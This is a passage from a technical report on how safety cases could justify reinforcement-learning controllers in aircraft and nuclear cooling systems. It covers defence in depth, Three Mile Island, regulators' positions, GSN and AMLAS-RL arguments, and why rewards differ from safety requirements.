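| A (catastrophic) | The same restriction as level B | A safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, with every range of uncertainty tested | Safeguards against undesirable actions, with contingency plans |

This goes further than the general objectives for machine learning. It treats the simulator as something to certify and calls for evidence about sequences of actions. At levels A and B, developers also need safeguards that detect when the aircraft no longer performs as it did in training, for instance because an actuator has become slow.

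The requirement for policies at levels A and B is very hard to meet as written. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that nobody can fully explain or predict a neural-network policy, so they restrict it to combinations of states and actions that have already been tested. But airspeed and angle of attack vary continuously, and an aircraft will hardly ever return to exactly the same state. The developers would have to group similar states and argue that one test represents the whole group. Dividing each of the trim policy's seven inputs into 100 steps would produce $10^{14}$ groups. Testing each group once would take a little over three years at a million tests a second, and a policy's output can still change within a group.

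The ban on temporarily bad states is also a problem in an emergency, when every available action may lead through one. Ribeiro and colleagues want to stop an agent from passing through danger on its way to a reward, which is sensible in normal flight. But a pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose and losing height, and a policy that is never allowed to give up safety margin could not do the same. Ribeiro and colleagues do ask developers to declare such states in advance and assess their risk, but their stricter levels do not allow the agent to enter them.

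The 737 MAX is also a reason for care in grading applications by autonomy. The definition of level D relies on a human operator to cover the reduced safety margin, so an application could be given the lightest requirements because its developers expect a person to catch its mistakes. Boeing's engineers made the same assumption about 737 MAX pilots. A sound grading would need evidence that people can catch the particular policy's mistakes in time while other alarms are sounding.

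## How a cooling controller fits into a nuclear plant's safety case

Aviation engineers begin with a function, such as automatic trim, and ask how badly it could fail, whereas nuclear engineers begin with a few things the plant must always achieve and ask what equipment will still achieve them after something breaks. The evidence a cooling controller needs depends mainly on whether it is part of that equipment or the thing that breaks.

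### From safety functions to operating limits

A *safety function* is something a plant must achieve to prevent or limit harm. A reactor has three basic ones: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining radioactive material. The plant must keep achieving all three after a shutdown. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 just after it shuts down, and more than 10 a day later.

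Analysts list the faults that could threaten these functions, such as a burst pipe or a stopped pump. They then select the *design-basis accidents*, the faults on the list that the plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. They analyse each one from the least favourable state that the operating rules allow, and assume that some of the safety equipment also fails.

The 2014 edition of ONR's safety assessment principles generally lets analysts leave out internal faults that they expect less than once in 100,000 years. Analysts can't easily apply that exemption to a learned controller. According to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. Without that probability, analysts have to assume that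 the controller will send a wrong command and show that the plant stays safe when it does.

Nuclear plants use *defence in depth*, several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels.

| Level | Aim | Example for a cooling system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | Sound pipes and a well-tuned flow controller |
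| 2 | Detect and correct departures | Lowering power when a pump slows |
| 3 | Control design-basis accidents | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit damage in a severe accident | Portable pumps |
| 5 | Limit harm outside the plant | Sheltering or evacuating people nearby |

Engineers then classify the equipment, which determines which standards apply. In British practice, they sort safety functions into categories A, B and C by importance, and equipment into classes 1, 2 and 3 by how much a function depends on it. The main equipment for a category A function belongs to class 1. CNSC, ONR and NRC list two international standards, both written for conventional software: IEC 60880 for software that performs category A functions, and IEC 62138 for categories B and C.

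This work finally produces a set of operating limits. Every British nuclear site licence requires the safety case to identify the limits and conditions that safety depends on, which ONR also calls operating rules. They might cover the highest permitted coolant temperature or the number of pumps that must be ready to start. The 240 tonnes of water that the invented plant kept in reserve would be one such limit.

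The accident analysis assumes that the plant starts within these limits. Suppose the rules for a hypothetical reactor allow coolant to enter at up to 300 degrees. Analysts calculate that after the loss of a pump the coolant would peak at 338, below the 345 at which fuel damage might begin. A learned controller then raises the entry temperature to 310 because the plant makes more electricity that way. The plant runs normally, and no alarm sounds. But if the peak rises degree for degree with the starting temperature, losing a pump would now take the coolant to 348. The safety case no longer covers the loss of a pump, so something other than the controller must enforce the 300-degree limit.

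### The control system and the protection system

Two systems act on a reactor's cooling. The *control system* works continuously, adjusting pumps, valves and control rods to hold temperature, pressure and power near the values the operators want. The *protection system* normally just takes measurements and compares them with fixed limits. If enough of its sensors show that the plant has crossed a limit, it drops the control rods and, where necessary, starts emergency cooling. US design rules require engineers to separate the two systems so that the protection system can still work if the control system fails.

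The separation greatly reduces what anyone has to prove about a controller. Suppose a plant's target is that a dangerous fault should meet a failed protection system no more than once in 100,000 years, and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. If $d$ is the number of demands per year, then

$$d \times 10^{-4} \le 10^{-5}, \quad \text{so} \quad d \le 0.1.$$

The plant can tolerate one demand on its protection system every ten years. If other faults cause half of those demands, the cooling controller may cause one every 20 years. That is a modest reliability requirement for industrial equipment. A controller that took over the protection system's job would have to work 9,999 times out of 10,000, in conditions that the plant might never have experienced.

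| The controller's job | If it sends a wrong command | What engineers must mainly prove |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting coolant flow while the reactor runs | The protection system shuts the reactor down | Wrong commands are rare, and none can disable the protection or act faster than it can |
| Removing heat after shutdown | The core may overheat unless another system takes over | The controller works almost every time, or an independent system can replace it |
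| Deciding when to shut the reactor down | A dangerous fault may continue | The controller recognises almost every dangerous fault |

Software can increase the demands on the protection system without acting directly on the reactor. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended, which raises $d$ in the arithmetic above.

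As with the trim computer and its monitor, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. They would not be if the systems shared a sensor, or if the controller could hold shut a valve that emergency cooling needs. Many plants use some of the same pumps and valves for ordinary cooling and for cooling after shutdown, so a controller could move from the first row of the table to the second within a day. Designers can prevent this by giving the protection system's signals priority, so that a shutdown disconnects the learned controller from the shared equipment.

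### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires an operator to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if it already meets numerical targets. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains the usual test, which comes from the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The operator must adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR reduces this to asking what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure doesn't count.

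For familiar equipment, operators can usually make a safety case by following relevant good practice, meaning controls that inspectors already accept in similar circumstances. ONR treats good practice as only a starting point in novel cases, so an operator proposing a learned cooling controller would have to argue much of the case from first principles.

The test can reject a controller that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would approve. Suppose a learned controller saves £50,000 of electricity a year compared with a conventional one, but adds a one-in-50,000 chance each year of an accident costing £1 billion. The expected harm is

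$$\frac{1}{50{,}000} \times £1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = £20{,}000 \text{ a year}.$$

Keeping the conventional controller is itself a way to reduce risk, and it costs the operator the £50,000 saving. The operator must therefore show that £50,000 is grossly disproportionate to the £20,000 of harm, not merely larger than it. A ratio of 2.5 is probably not grossly disproportionate, although ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative and the law fixes no ratio. The calculation also depends on a failure probability that, according to the three regulators, nobody yet knows how to calculate.

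Adelard identifies three arguments an operator might make for an AI component. The plant may tolerate any output the component can produce, other equipment or people may prevent its errors from causing harm, or the component may remove more risk than it adds. The first looks easiest for a cooling controller, because a mechanical stop on a valve can keep the flow within a safe range. But Adelard points out that the same stop would make a random number generator safe. The operator still has to show that the learned controller is preferable to a conventional one.

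Engineers already know how to build conventional cooling controllers, which provides a good backup for a learned one. It also makes it harder to explain why the plant needs the learned one at all. Adelard notes both effects for tasks that conventional software can do.

### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania kept its cooling water liquid by holding it at high pressure. A tank called the pressuriser, connected to the cooling loop, contained water with steam above it. The steam absorbed small changes in the water's volume. If water filled the tank, a slight change in temperature could cause a pressure surge and damage the pipes, so operators learned in training not to let it fill.

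On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling loop rose, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again within seconds but stuck open. Its indicator light on the control panel went out anyway, because the light showed the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position.

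Water and steam escaped and the pressure fell. After about two minutes the emergency injection pumps started automatically and forced in roughly 1,000 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressuriser kept rising, partly because of the injection and partly because water was moving towards the open valve. Soon steam forming elsewhere in the loop was also pushing water into the pressuriser. The operators had no instrument that showed the water level above the core. They concluded from the pressuriser level that the loop had too much water, stopped one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute.

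The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that the valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, and later inspections found that about half the core had melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the injection pumps running.

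After more than an hour, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were moving a mixture of steam and water. The operators made a second decision of the same kind and switched the pumps off to prevent damage. This was a good reason for the pumps, but the flow of that mixture had been carrying heat away from the core.

An investigator can explain both decisions afterwards from the training, the instruments and the log, and neither was reckless. A learned controller with a penalty for overfilling the pressuriser could easily have learned the same habit. The automatic protection started the injection pumps when it should have, but it failed to save the core because someone who misunderstood the situation had the authority to turn them down. That is a strong argument against giving a learned controller the same authority, however well it manages the pressuriser in normal operation.

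### Procedures that rank the safety functions

Before the Three Mile Island (TMI) accident, emergency procedures mostly required operators to identify what had happened and then follow the instructions for that event. A crew that didn't recognise a leak would not open the leak procedure. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* required utilities to reanalyse accidents and improve their procedures. The industry developed *symptom-based* procedures, which tell operators how to respond to measurements such as temperature and pressure even if they don't know the cause.

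The procedures for reactors designed by Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, also rank the functions that the crew must protect:

1. Keep the chain reaction stopped.
2. Keep the core cooled.
3. Keep somewhere for the heat to go, normally the steam generators.
4. Protect the reactor vessel and cooling loop from damaging pressure and sudden cooling.
5. Protect the containment building.
6. Keep the right amount of water in the cooling loop.

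The crew checks each function with a short chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a colour. Red means the function is in serious danger, and the crew must interrupt what it is doing to restore it. If two functions are red, the crew restores the one higher on the list first. The pressuriser's level belongs to the sixth function, so the operators at Three Mile Island in effect protected the last function on the list at the expense of the second.

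The procedures also state when a crew may stop emergency injection. The exact numbers vary from plant to plant, but four conditions must hold together:

- The coolant is below its boiling point by a stated margin.
- The steam generators can remove heat.
- The pressure is steady or rising.
- The pressuriser holds at least a minimum amount of water.

The operators in 1979 could have confidently confirmed the fourth condition. The third failed because the pressure was falling. The second failed because closed valves blocked the emergency supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes. The first failed when water in the loop started to boil, within about a minute of the operators reducing injection. A crew following this rule would have left the pumps running even without discovering the stuck valve.

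This is the closest existing nuclear practice comes to justifying each action by a safety plan. Before stopping a pump, the crew uses conditions that analysts worked out beforehand to check the action against the state of the whole plant, rather than considering only whether it would improve the reading that worries them.

With a reward function, a better pressuriser level can offset some loss of core cooling, which a ranked list of functions does not allow. Putting very large weights on the higher-ranked functions would only mean that larger gains were needed to offset a loss, and small risks to the core could still be worth taking for steady gains elsewhere. The ranking is safer as a separate rule that the controller cannot trade against.

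However, the procedures leave some judgement to the crew, who have to notice when an instrument is wrong, decide how urgently to act on a less serious warning, and sometimes ask for help when the charts don't fit the situation. Turning the procedures into software would keep the ranking but lose that judgement.

### Where regulators would place a learned cooling controller

The 2024 paper by three nuclear regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC, is the closest thing to a shared international position on nuclear AI, though they state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance. The regulators sort uses of AI into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. A failure would have little or no effect on safety in regions one and two, and a significant effect in regions three and four. The AI informs people or works with them in regions one and three, and acts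 with at most human supervision in regions two and four.

A program that recommends a coolant flow for an operator to approve would fall in region three, assuming that a bad recommendation could affect safety. A learned controller that sets the flow itself would fall in region four, where the regulators give "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms" as an example. A learned controller that only cooled the plant's offices would fall in region two. Regions three and four differ in whether someone has time to check the program's output. An operator can check a recommendation before acting on it, but may have no reasonable chance to check a command that reaches the valve at once.

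Region four is broad enough to include both a controller that trims coolant flow and one that decides when to shut down the reactor, although by the earlier arithmetic they need very different evidence. The regulators partly make up for this by allowing two approaches. Either the AI must work properly, or more robust equipment must limit the effects when it doesn't. A flow controller can use the second approach.

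CNSC, ONR and NRC also prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can understand its failures more completely. They write that an AI system could be "very challenging to justify" where the consequences of failure are high enough, and that conventional equipment may sometimes be unable to intervene in time. Their most useful suggestion for a cooling controller is to have conventional devices limit its outputs, so that trust depends on the whole arrangement rather than on the learned component.

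Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, makes finer distinctions. Its first risk table rates systems by autonomy. Those that inform or advise are low risk, those with "limited control" are medium and those with full autonomy are high. Adelard's companion report defines limited control as making simple decisions of limited scope under some human oversight, and gives the example of controlling the flow rate through a pipe. A controller for one coolant valve fits this definition almost exactly. One that plans a sequence of actions across pumps, valves and control rods would count as fully autonomous.

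The second table combines the effect of a failure with how easily conventional monitors or people could detect it.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failure | Low | Medium | High |

The same cooling controller can appear in several cells. If it overheats the coolant, a thermometer detects the problem, and the risk might be low or medium. The invented controller that slowly drained the emergency tank poses a high risk, because losing half the emergency cooling is a significant effect and the failure was undetectable. Its monitor measured only temperature, and every reading looked normal. Adding a level gauge to the monitor would move the failure up a row without changing the controller.

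Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of this table because it may be hard to determine for a learning algorithm. The ratings therefore help an operator decide what to examine most closely, but they cannot replace the calculation in a safety case.

The route map then sets out four cases for deployment. The cooling examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Case | Adelard's example | A cooling example |
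|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting maintenance | Predicting when a pump bearing will wear out |
| Some safety risk, which the wider system can contain | Limited control with hard limits on the output | Trimming coolant flow within a range that conventional equipment enforces |
| Some safety risk that is hard to contain, but tolerable consequences | A neural network whose decisions a simpler program can veto | Coordinating several pumps and valves at a small research reactor |
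| Safety-critical, with tight constraints and an ALARP argument | None | Running emergency cooling |

The flow controller in the second row is the most realistic candidate. The third case can rely on a safe state that the plant reaches when the AI fails. A waste-sorting robot can stop and wait for an engineer, but a large reactor's cooling system often has no such safe state.

Adelard advises developing and testing assurance methods for systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. This is sensible for cooling, since one valve with a fixed range has few ways to fail. It may allow too much or too little flow, or it may *hunt*, opening and closing repeatedly although conditions are steady. Adelard's companion report warns about hunting because a learned policy can respond sharply to slight measurement noise. Hunting would wear out the valve even if it never broke a temperature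 limit.

Progress along the route map has been slow. Adelard produced the first version in *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which found that ONR's principles were sound but that their guidance needed interpreting for AI. According to the 2026 update, the industry is still in the early stages of the first of three phases. The update predicts that operators will not be able to justify critical systems until the third phase, which it places three to ten years away.

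ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a seven-month project in which regulators and four nuclear operators worked through mock assurance cases for inspecting welds and for characterising and sorting waste. They found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging for AI in general but has limited relevance to a cooling controller, because all the systems learned from labelled examples, none used reinforcement learning, and other steps in the work could catch many of their mistakes. A doubtful weld image can also wait until a radiographer has time to look at it, whereas a pump command cannot wait for human review.

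In the sandbox report, ONR also summarizes the Adelard research. It reports that researchers have not found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but it sees signs that a suitable design around the AI may allow operators to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. This summary is consistent with using a learned controller that makes small adjustments to normal cooling within limits set by other equipment, but it offers little support for using one to run emergency cooling.

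### Plants that need no human action

Part 53, a new American licensing route for nuclear reactors, came into force in April 2026. The existing Part 50 rules were based on reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to request exemptions (NRC, 2026). Part 53 applies to any type of reactor and gives designers more flexibility where risk analysis supports it.

It also provides for plants that need no human action to mitigate accidents. Such a plant might be small enough to lose its remaining heat to the surrounding air without pumps or an operator. The proposed rule of October 2024 called these plants "self-reliant-mitigation facilities" and gave them simpler operator licensing. Their operators have less effect on the outcome of an accident because the plant should stay safe without their help.

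A reactor that stays safe with every pump stopped is in some ways a good setting for a learned cooling controller, because the worst the controller can do by stopping the pumps is interrupt the electricity supply. The controller's developers would mostly have to show that it cannot interfere with the natural cooling, for example by closing an air duct or leaving the reactor hotter than the accident analysis assumes.

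Without an operator, however, other failures are more serious. A controller that slowly wears out equipment may run for months before anyone notices. The new category concerns how a plant survives accidents, and does not amount to approval of the software that runs the plant in normal operation.

The 2024 proposal also covered *load following*, in which a plant changes its output to match electricity demand. It allowed automatic load following if a protection system, an automated control system or a qualified operator could immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. A learned controller could therefore work out how to deliver a change in power, as long as a separate system or an operator could refuse the change.

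### What learned control could add

Load following is the best argument for using a learned controller in normal operation. As wind and solar power supply more electricity, a nuclear plant may have to change its output more often. Each change alters coolant temperatures and stresses metal parts. It also changes the amount of xenon, a neutron-absorbing gas that continues to build up in the fuel for hours after power falls. A conventional controller tuned for steady operation may respond to each effect as it appears. A learned policy could act earlier, allowing a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later.

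Adelard says that AI may be better than conventional software at reducing temperature swings during such changes, and that the task suits strict limits on outputs. Smoother control could also improve safety by causing fewer demands on the protection system, which would give the operator an ALARP argument that doesn't depend on saving money. That argument would require comparing the AI with a well-tuned conventional controller, because outperforming an old, badly tuned one would show only that the plant needed a better controller.

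A learned controller has much less to improve in safety functions. Emergency cooling has to deliver plenty of water soon enough, and it hardly matters if it uses 3 per cent more electricity than necessary. A fixed temperature limit and a set of pumps can do that, and an inspector can understand how they work. Learned control would therefore help least in the functions that need the strongest proof, which seems to me a better reason to keep it out of them than any general distrust of AI.

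Degraded conditions are the hardest case for this position, because they are where a learned controller could help most and where its developers would know least about what it would do. When a pump has failed and the plant no longer behaves as its designers expected, a controller that can adapt may be far more useful than it is in normal operation. In the submarine loop, for example, a vessel that can keep some power after losing a pump may be safer than one that shuts down. But Adelard warns that AI is more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that its training data represent poorly, including those that arise when other components fail.

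Engineers can accept some of that trade before the protection system has to act. After a pump slows, a learned controller might reduce power and rebalance the flow within fixed limits, while the protection system remains ready to shut the reactor down. After shutdown, conventional equipment should take over the cooling. If that equipment also fails, a learned system might suggest how to use the remaining pumps and water, but the crew would have to judge its advice with little time and unreliable instruments, conditions much like those the operators faced at Three Mile Island.

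## Building the safety argument for a reinforcement learning component

The most realistic job for a learned controller in a nuclear plant is to adjust coolant flow within limits that other equipment enforces. Its developers still have to connect the requirement to keep removing heat from the core with a claim about a neural network that outputs a pump speed. That takes a chain of intermediate claims, and a reviewer needs to see how they fit together.

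### A notation for safety arguments

The arguments in safety cases were once written almost entirely in prose. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, this often made them unclear and badly structured. Researchers at York began developing GSN in the early 1990s so that engineers could draw the argument as a diagram. The defence, transport, nuclear and medical device industries now use it.

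In Goal Structuring Notation, a *goal*, drawn as a rectangle, contains one claim. A *strategy*, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a *solution*, drawn as a circle, refers to a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and the author's reasons for a choice. A small hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) forbids loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

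The earlier argument about a coolant limit of 340 kelvin would look like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

- Goal: no command from the controller can raise the coolant above 340 kelvin.
  - Assumption: the cut-off device's thermometer reads correctly.
  - Strategy: show that a separate device removes the heat in time.
    - Goal: the device cuts the heaters at 338 kelvin whatever the controller commands.
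      - Solution: test records for the device.
    - Goal: the coolant warms by less than two kelvin after the heaters go off.
      - Solution: thermal calculation for the loop.

The prose version did not mention the thermometer. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. It applies to everything beneath the claim it is attached to, so a reviewer knows what to challenge. The Assurance Case Working Group recommends reviewing a diagram by arguing against it, and warns that using the notation does not make an argument true.

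### An early argument for reinforcement learning

Bragg and Habli drew a GSN argument for reinforcement learning in 2018. They had in mind a system that keeps learning in service, so they organised the argument around changes in its behaviour. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and four claims support it:

- The system's present configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to a reward or a cost, the change introduces no new hazard.
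- If no safe change is available, the system can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state provides at least minimum safety, perhaps with fewer functions.

Bragg and Habli did not include the evidence for these claims in their paper, so their diagram is a list of things to prove. It also fits a fixed policy awkwardly. Once learning has stopped, the claim about safe changes matters little, and the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the present configuration is safe, which they marked as undeveloped.

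An aircraft or a large reactor cannot simply switch off, so failing safe usually means handing control to something else, and the handover can be dangerous too. Bragg and Habli give the example of a self-driving car that keeps control until its speed is low enough for a human driver to take over.

### From a duty to a requirement on a model

The University of York later developed a method for producing the missing evidence, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each ending with a GSN pattern for developers to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, lists 34 items of evidence for the full AMLAS process. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace.

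Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, show how to turn a system's duty into a requirement on a model. In their example, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians at a crossing when it is 50 metres away. The car's vision model draws boxes around people in an image, so the model is required to draw no box more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Testers can check this requirement against labelled images.

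The translation works because a person can draw the correct box to compare with the model's output. A pump policy has no equivalent set of correct answers, and AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. They point out that an RL controller acts on the system directly, so the requirements on the policy largely coincide with those on the system. The two sets of requirements overlap more as the policy controls more of the system.

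| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the RL component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | The allocated requirements | Requirements that RL engineers can work with |
| 3. Data management | The RL requirements | Data requirements and their justification; plans for training, internal testing and verification |
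| 4. Learning | The RL requirements; the training and internal test plans | A trained policy, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The RL requirements, the verification plan and the policy | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | The system requirements and descriptions, the policy and a set of operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

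The third stage changes most. In AMLAS it produces datasets, but an RL agent generates its own data as it acts, so in AMLAS-RL it produces plans instead. The qualities required of a dataset in AMLAS become requirements for the simulator and the training. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy) and cover the operating conditions (completeness), its sensor readings must resemble those of the deployed system (relevance), and training must return to important situations often enough (balance). For a cooling controller, balance might mean training on many episodes with a failing pump, although such failures are rare in a real plant.

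### The simulated vehicle

Imrie and colleagues try the process on the simulated delivery vehicle with the 20-step limit. The vehicle must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The policy receives 48 numbers from range sensors and sets the speeds of two wheels.

A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, put the cargo at substantial risk. A collision matters partly because people have to go and retrieve the damaged vehicle. The first stage therefore produced three requirements:

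- Arrival: the vehicle reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- Exposure: the vehicle is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
- Collision: there is to be no collision with the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1".

The second stage left these unchanged because the policy controls the whole vehicle. In the third stage, the developers planned to train for 500 episodes with objects in random positions, then run 1,000 trials of their own. A separate verification team planned 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle starts close to the obstacle. The developers could not see the verification plan, so they could not tune the policy to pass those trials.

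The verification team also used a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour.

| | Reached the goal with energy left | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, as checked | At least 60% | No more than 20 | No more than 10% |
| Developers' trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Random verification trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
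| Trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the policy did not meet the arrival and exposure requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage, so the example never produces a policy fit to deploy, and they describe the sixth stage only hypothetically. That failure seems to me the best argument for the method, because the policy would have passed if it had been tested only in random trials. The weakness appeared because a separate team asked where the vehicle was likely to perform poorly.

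The supporting evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. In the developers' trials, the policy met the arrival requirement by a margin of two missions in 1,000. The model checker's agreement adds little, because the team estimated the probabilities it used from 5,000 more runs of the same simulator. Imrie and colleagues treat that simulator as a perfect copy of the vehicle, which they can do because there is no physical vehicle yet. They plan to repeat the work with a real robot.

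The requirements themselves have problems. The collision requirement presumably means that no more than one mission in ten may end in a collision, but its wording could mean several things. The exposure requirement is a limit on each mission, yet the team checks it with an average. Suppose four missions in five spend 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spends 57.5. The average is

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 57.5 = 15.5,$$

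almost exactly the reported result, although one mission in five spends nearly three times the permitted time there.

Engineers can also introduce errors when they turn a requirement into a formula. The paper's properties for the model checker swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first property, as written, requires the vehicle to collide in at least 60 per cent of missions. The results show what the team meant, and the mistake is probably only in the printed text, but a safety argument still needs a claim that each formula matches its requirement, with evidence that somebody checked.

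The targets are also much less strict than aviation's. If a mission lasted an hour, the collision limit would be 10,000 times what aviation allows for a major failure and 100 million times what it allows for a catastrophic one. AMLAS takes acceptable risk as an input, so developers could apply the same six stages to stricter targets. However, the same evidence would not show that a system met those targets, because a few hundred trials cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

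### Single actions and sequences

Imrie and colleagues prefer judging sequences of steps to labelling single actions as safe. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, go further and conclude that safety is a property of policies. In their small mathematical example, two policies begin with the same action in the same state. Under one, the agent keeps at least an 80 per cent chance of being able to return to the start, while under the other it is certain to end in a trap. The shared action is therefore neither safe nor unsafe by itself.

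Taken literally, this makes it impossible to justify every action, since there would be nothing about an individual action to justify. But an action also changes what can happen next, so a reviewer can ask whether the system can still avoid failure after it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a safe action as one that can lead only to states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely.

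Suppose the delivery vehicle has already spent 17 steps in unsafe zones and enters a wide one, where the quickest way out is always to turn back. It can go two steps in and still leave with a total of exactly 20, which is the limit. A third step inward also brings the total to 20, so that step does not itself break the limit. It is still unacceptable, because the vehicle can then no longer get out without exceeding the limit.

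The verdict depends on history, because the same step would be harmless if only 5 steps had been used. The state must therefore include the number of steps used and, for the invented cooling controller, the water level in the tank it drained. A reviewer can then judge one action at a time while still accounting for the sequence that led to it.

The system must also be able to find the way back. In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent knows that one of two routes leads home but not which one, so going on is intuitively unsafe. A cooling loop could present the same problem. If coolant flow falls because a pump has slowed, the remedy is to speed the pump up. If it falls because vapour bubbles are forming inside the pump, speeding it up may make things worse. Recovery is possible in both cases, but a backup controller that cannot tell them apart may choose the wrong remedy.

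Small probabilities of failure cause more trouble. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) extends the idea of recovery to uncertain systems by calling an action irrecoverable at level $p$ if even the best later choices leave a probability of failure of at least $p$. Suppose $p$ is 1 per cent, and an aircraft repeatedly takes an action with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, after which it could always land safely. Every action passes the test. After 200 of them, the chance that a disaster has occurred is

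$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63.$$

Recovery is therefore a good test of a single action when engineers can rule out failure completely. Otherwise, each action also uses up part of a risk allowance shared by all actions, and the safety plan has to set that allowance.

### Why a reward is not a requirement

A safety requirement is a condition that a system either meets or does not, whereas a reward is a score for the training algorithm to increase. The delivery vehicle earned points for moving closer to its goal, lost 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and lost 10 for a collision. This reward did not include the hazard study's limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones. The penalty for the twenty-first step was 0.1, the same as for the first, so the agent had no way to learn the limit. The reward also penalised one collision as much as 100 steps in unsafe zones, and nothing in the hazard study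 supports that ratio.

The published reward formula also has a sign error. Imrie and colleagues print the costs as negative numbers and then subtract them, so a collision would add 10 points. The trained vehicle mostly avoided the obstacle, which suggests that the code was correct. But a reviewer who used the published formula as the specification for the vehicle's behavior would have approved a vehicle that seeks collisions.

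There is a serious argument for relying on rewards. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that, under mild assumptions, any penalty for failure above some finite size makes the best-scoring controller safe wherever safety is possible.

The proof is hard to use in a safety case because it concerns the best possible controller in a system without randomness, and training usually finds only an approximation to that controller. Massiani and colleagues add that engineers often cannot calculate how large the penalty must be. Choosing a very large penalty can cause numerical problems and poor exploration.

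In the simulated tasks of *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), penalties improved the agents' behaviour but did not stop them from breaking limits. Agents whose actions passed through a correcting layer never broke them. A good reward may make a policy more likely to pass its tests, but the safety argument must rest on the tests and on the equipment around the policy.

A reward also cannot include every condition that matters. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that scores well by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its cargo. The requirements don't mention direction because nobody expected it to matter. Imrie and colleagues want the deployment team to look for such patterns, which is one reason the log of erroneous behaviour has to cover sequences of states.

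### Limiting an average

Researchers often separate safety from reward by giving each its own total. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action earns a reward $r$ and may also incur a cost $c$, for example one point for each minute that coolant spends above its temperature limit. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, give the standard problem, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

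$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

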